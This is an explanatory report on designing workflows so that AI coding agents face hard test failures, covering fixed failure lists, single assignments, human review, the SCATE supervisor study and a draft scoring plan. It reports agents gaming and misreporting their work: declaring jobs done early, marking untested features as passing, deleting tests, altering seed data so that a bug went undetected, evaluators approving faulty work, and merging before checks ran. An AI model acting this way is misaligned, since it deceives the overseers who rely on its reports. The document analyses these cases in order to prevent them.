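A team can make hard failures difficult to skip by keeping the list of failures out of the agent's control, assigning them one at a time, and having a person approve any that the agent sets aside. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from engineers describing their own projects. The best measurements come from the SCATE study, but its agents were writing tests, not repairing a program.

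### A list the agent can't shorten

The agent needs a list of everything that still fails, and fixing something should be the only way to shorten it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a list like this. The company's engineers had asked Claude to build web applications over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Late in a project, an agent would see that some features already worked and declare the job done.

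The engineers therefore had the first agent list everything the finished application should do. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. The engineers told later agents to change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and said that removing or editing tests was unacceptable.

They stored the list as JSON because agents were less likely to overwrite it than a file in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. But as AI Engineer (2026) notes in a summary of a talk on the method, the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

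The field that agents were allowed to change was also unreliable. Anthropic found that agents tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. They would run small tests and not notice that a feature didn't work for a user. Giving them tools to use the application through a browser helped a great deal.

Course material from WalkingLabs suggests a safer arrangement in which the agent can only request a check, and separate software runs it and updates the list. This design has no reported results, but it would be easy to use in the 1,000-test project, where every entry is already an automated test.

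Blocking all edits to test files would go too far, because the agent also has to add and update tests. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a programmer describes adding one line to the agent's instructions: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage". The agent never tried to delete the tests again. This is one person's experience, and the line wouldn't discourage padding with easy tests, which can also keep coverage up.

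### One failure per assignment

An agent with a complete list can still choose the easiest item each time. Assigning one named failure removes that choice.

The largest example of a similar arrangement is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in early 2026, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents worked on it for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, and if two tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. While many tests were failing, each agent worked on a different one, and the test suite reached a 99% pass rate.

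Cursor had also let agents claim their own tasks, and they avoided the hard ones until the company introduced planners and workers. Carlini had no planner, and his agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem. His arrangement may have worked better because the tasks were failing tests, so an agent couldn't complete one by making a small, safe change somewhere else. That is a guess, since neither Cursor nor Carlini reported how many hard tasks the agents avoided.

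The arrangement stopped working when only one huge task remained, compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). All 16 agents kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's changes. To split the job, Carlini wrote software that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault involved the selected files, and the software could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC instead. This let each agent fix different bugs in different files.

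A team could split the parser's nested-input test in a similar way. One assignment would be to track the nesting depth, another to record where each list began, and a third to continue parsing after an error. Each would have its own temporary test, but the original failure would stay open until the full nested-input test passed.

Assigning a failure to an agent doesn't guarantee a fix. Carlini's agents never got their compiler to generate small enough code for the 16-bit mode in which a PC starts up. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this code, and theirs took more than 60. The finished compiler uses GCC for that step, which Carlini calls cheating.

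Stronger models may also need less of this structure. In a later project, Anthropic again had agents build applications one feature at a time, but dropped that rule after Opus 4.6 came out because the new model could manage a long build without it. The rule may still be useful for returning to old failures, since that is a different task from building new features.

### SCATE

Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) observed in *SCATE* that when agents are asked to write tests covering as much of a program as possible, they drift towards simple methods, avoid complex logic and stop early.

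In one example, Google's Gemini CLI agent was asked to maximise test coverage of `DefaultParser`, Java code that interprets command-line options. The agent reported that it had generated and verified the tests. When asked about coverage, it gave figures of about 42% of lines and 31% of branches.

Their remedy is a supervisor, a small program that chooses what happens after each round of work. It has three options:

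- **Default:** give the agent the standard prompt again.
- **Analysis:** also give it a tool that lists up to ten poorly covered methods, with the most important untested path through each.
- **Stop:** end the work on this piece of code.

The supervisor bases its choice on the size and complexity of the code, its links to other code, and how much remains uncovered. It predicts the reward for each option and adds a bonus to Default and Analysis where it is uncertain, so that it keeps exploring. After each round, it uses the reward it received to update its predictions. Researchers call this type of learning a contextual bandit.

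The reward depends on how much of the missing coverage the agent gained:

gain = ½ × (rise in line coverage / lines previously uncovered + rise in branch coverage / branches previously uncovered)

reward = gain × (1 + ln(1 + c)) − cost in dollars

Here c is the number of methods and decision points that the tests reached for the first time. A round with no gain earns −0.5 minus its cost, and stopping earns zero.

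Suppose c is 10 and a round costing 9 cents raises line coverage of `DefaultParser` from 42% to 52% and branch coverage from 31% to 41%. The gain is ½ × (10/58 + 10/69), or 0.159, and the reward is 0.159 × 3.40 − 0.09, or about 0.45. If the round had achieved nothing, the reward would have been −0.59.

This formula gives more credit for progress on the last, hardest code. Raising both kinds of coverage from 90% to 95% gives a gain of 0.5, while raising them from 40% to 45% gives only 0.08.

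After each round, SCATE keeps the new tests only if they compile, pass and don't lower coverage. Gu and colleagues trained the supervisor on 40 complex Java classes (units of code) and evaluated it on 80 others, using Gemini CLI with a small, cheap model. These are the averages per class:

| Set-up | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, standard prompt | 50.5% | 43.8% | Not reported | $0.08 |
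| Eight rounds, standard prompt | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | $0.80 |
| Eight rounds, Analysis each time | 74.7% | 67.5% | 58.1% | $0.57 |
| SCATE, 7.9 rounds on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | $0.69 |

The paper's headline gains for SCATE, 32.3 points in line coverage and 30.9 in branch coverage, are measured against a single run. Against eight unsupervised rounds of the standard prompt, the gains are only 5.5 and 4.5 points. So about five-sixths of the improvement in line coverage came from making the agent continue, which means it had stopped well short of what it could do.

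Using the Analysis prompt, which points the agent to uncovered code, in every round did slightly worse than repeating the standard prompt. The supervisor did best by mixing the two, using Analysis mostly on larger and more complex classes. The classes where it used Analysis still ended with only 76.6% of their lines covered, compared with 85.9% for classes where it used only the standard prompt.

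Training the supervisor took 13 hours and cost $48.40. Claude Code already covered 84.3% of lines in one run, and SCATE added 6.0 points while raising the cost per class from $0.52 to $1.14. A team with a strong agent may therefore gain less from a supervisor like this.

A repair project shouldn't copy SCATE's rules unchanged. SCATE's prompt lets the agent remove failing tests, and SCATE rejects any set of new tests that doesn't pass. A new test that exposed a real bug would fail, so the agent would have to drop it.

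### Separate agents for tests and repairs

The MONA experiment showed that an agent rewarded for passing its own tests can learn to write easy ones. A team using a finished model can't change the model's training, but the team could have one agent write the tests and another make them pass, and give the test writer no credit when they pass.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's later project, which separated the work from the judging by using a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on what would count as done. One stage had 27 criteria for a single editing tool. The evaluator then tried out the application as a user would, and the stage failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

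In one comparison, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the game in it didn't respond to the controls. Three agents, including a planner and an evaluator, built a version in which the game worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed.

Early versions of the evaluator often found real faults and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. They also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. The engineer had to read their logs and revise their instructions several times. A separate test-writing agent might need the same attention, because separating the role doesn't ensure that the agent will write demanding tests.

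With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth using only for work at the edge of the builder's ability. This suggests using a separate test writer in the 1,000-test project mainly for failures in the two hardest bands.

### Reports and failures set aside

After each assignment, the agent should report what it tried, what happened and what still fails. When Carlini's agents were stuck on a bug, they often kept notes of failed approaches, and a later session could read those notes. But notes can also narrow what an agent works on, as they did for the agent that spent an hour on the only open item in its own notes. Each session should start from the fixed list and use the notes only as background.

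The agent also needs an honest way to set a failure aside. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for the model to report an infeasible task or incorrect test instead of working around it. As with deleted tests, a person should decide whether to withdraw the task or test, because otherwise the easiest way for the agent to close a hard failure would be to call the test invalid.

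The agent can save the reviewer time by naming the failing check, quoting the relevant sentence of the specification and attaching its best attempt. If several failures share a cause, the reviewer can decide on them together.

### How the rules can fail

An agent can follow a rule exactly without achieving what the team wanted. Wahl (2026) describes a case from one of his own projects in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Human Experts*. Because the software handled money, he had forbidden the agent to change the test suite unless he approved a written plan. The agent never changed the suite, and every test passed, but someone using the program by hand found that some amounts were wrong.

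Wahl asked the agent to go through its past changes and explain how the tests had missed the bug. The agent had changed the seed data, the sample records that determined which cases the tests covered, and none of the remaining cases triggered the bug. When he restored the old data, tests began to fail. He fixed the bug and added the seed data to the list of things the agent must not change.

This is a single case, and it shows that the new data hid the bug but not why the agent changed the data. Still, the same thing could happen in the 1,000-test project if the saved tests used the project's current data, so the team should save the data, mocks and settings along with the tests. Wahl argues that no such list is ever complete, because people learn what belongs on it only after something goes wrong.

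Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, reports another single case. He had told an agent to write tests for every new behaviour, but none of the project's 154 tests covered its most important function. The agent also merged changes before the automatic checks had started, so no failed check could block them. A safer rule is to require a completed, successful check before anyone can merge.

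Counting only fixes to baseline failures also has problems. Suppose the agent redesigns the parser to pass the nested-input test and adds 300 lines of code. If added tests don't raise the score, the agent has no scoring incentive to test those lines. The table lists this and other ways the rules could fail, with a partial remedy for each.

| Rule | How it can fail | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
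| Credit only fixes to baseline failures | The agent writes code that handles only the tested input | Also require a held-out test of the same behaviour to pass |
| Let the agent report invalid tests | It calls a hard test invalid | Have a person decide, and give no credit for withdrawn tests |
| Give no credit for added tests | It stops testing new code | Require tests with each repair |
| Credit added tests that detect planted bugs | It records the program's current mistakes as correct | Check expected results against the specification |
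| Assign one failure at a time | It patches ten symptoms of one fault separately | Assign failures with a shared cause together |
| Reject changes that break passing tests | It avoids a redesign that would break things for a while | Let it work on a separate copy and check only the finished change |
| Require a report of attempts | It makes trivial attempts to fill the report | Compare a sample of reports with the transcripts |

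Adding a new rule after every problem has drawbacks too. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old rules had conflicted with each other or with users' requests. A team should keep its list of rules short and, when it changes models, check whether the rules still help.

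### A draft for the 1,000-test project

The agent could receive this instruction with each assignment:

> Fix the failure named below and work on nothing else. The program should meet the specification for every valid input, not just the one in the test. Don't change the saved tests or the data, mocks and settings they use. If you think the test is wrong, quote the part of the specification it contradicts, then stop and let a person decide. Add tests for any behaviour you change. Leaving a test failing is better than deleting it, skipping it or writing code that recognises its input. When you finish, list what you tried, what happened each time and what still fails.

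Each session would last up to two hours. If the failure is still unsolved, a new agent would try again with the first agent's report. After three unsuccessful sessions, a person would decide whether to split the failure, give it to a stronger model or a developer, or set it aside.

The team would score the work as follows:

1. Each baseline failure is worth its estimated hours of work, using the earlier weights of 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 8 points from the easiest band to the hardest.
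2. The agent earns the points when the saved test passes several times in a row, a held-out test of the same behaviour passes, and no other frozen test has broken.
3. It loses the points if the failure returns.
4. Added tests and withdrawn tests earn nothing.

In the five-week example, adding the 1,600 tests would earn no points, and fixing the nested-input test would earn 8 if it is in the hardest band.

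But points alone may not get hard failures attempted. Suppose an agent always picks the work that earns the most points per hour. It can earn 1 point an hour by fixing an easy failure that is worth 0.5 points and is certain to take half an hour. A hard failure is worth 8 points and takes two hours to attempt. With a 30% chance of fixing it, the agent can expect 0.3 × 8/2, or 1.2 points an hour, and would try it, but with a 10% chance it can expect only 0.4 and would choose the easy one. The agent would choose the hard failure only if its chance of success were above 25%.

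Raising the weights would lower that threshold, but no weight helps if the agent estimates its chance of success at zero. Assigning the agent a specific failure avoids this problem. The team can then keep the score for its own use, since an agent with one named task doesn't need it.

Nobody has tested the whole draft, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A fixed list that the agent can't shorten | Anthropic used a similar list but reports no comparison without one |
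| One failure per assignment | Carlini used a similar rule successfully, without a comparison |
| Further sessions on unfinished work | Gu and colleagues measured a large gain from extra rounds, but for writing tests |
| Rejecting changes that break passing tests | Carlini added this after agents kept breaking working features, but didn't measure its effect |
| Preferring a failing test to a deleted one | One programmer's experience |
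| Reporting a wrong test instead of working around it | Anthropic recommends this but gives no measurements |
| A person's approval for setting a failure aside | Reasoning only |
| A required report of attempts | Engineers have used similar notes, but the effect on hard failures is only reasoned |
| The points, and no credit for added tests | Reasoning only |
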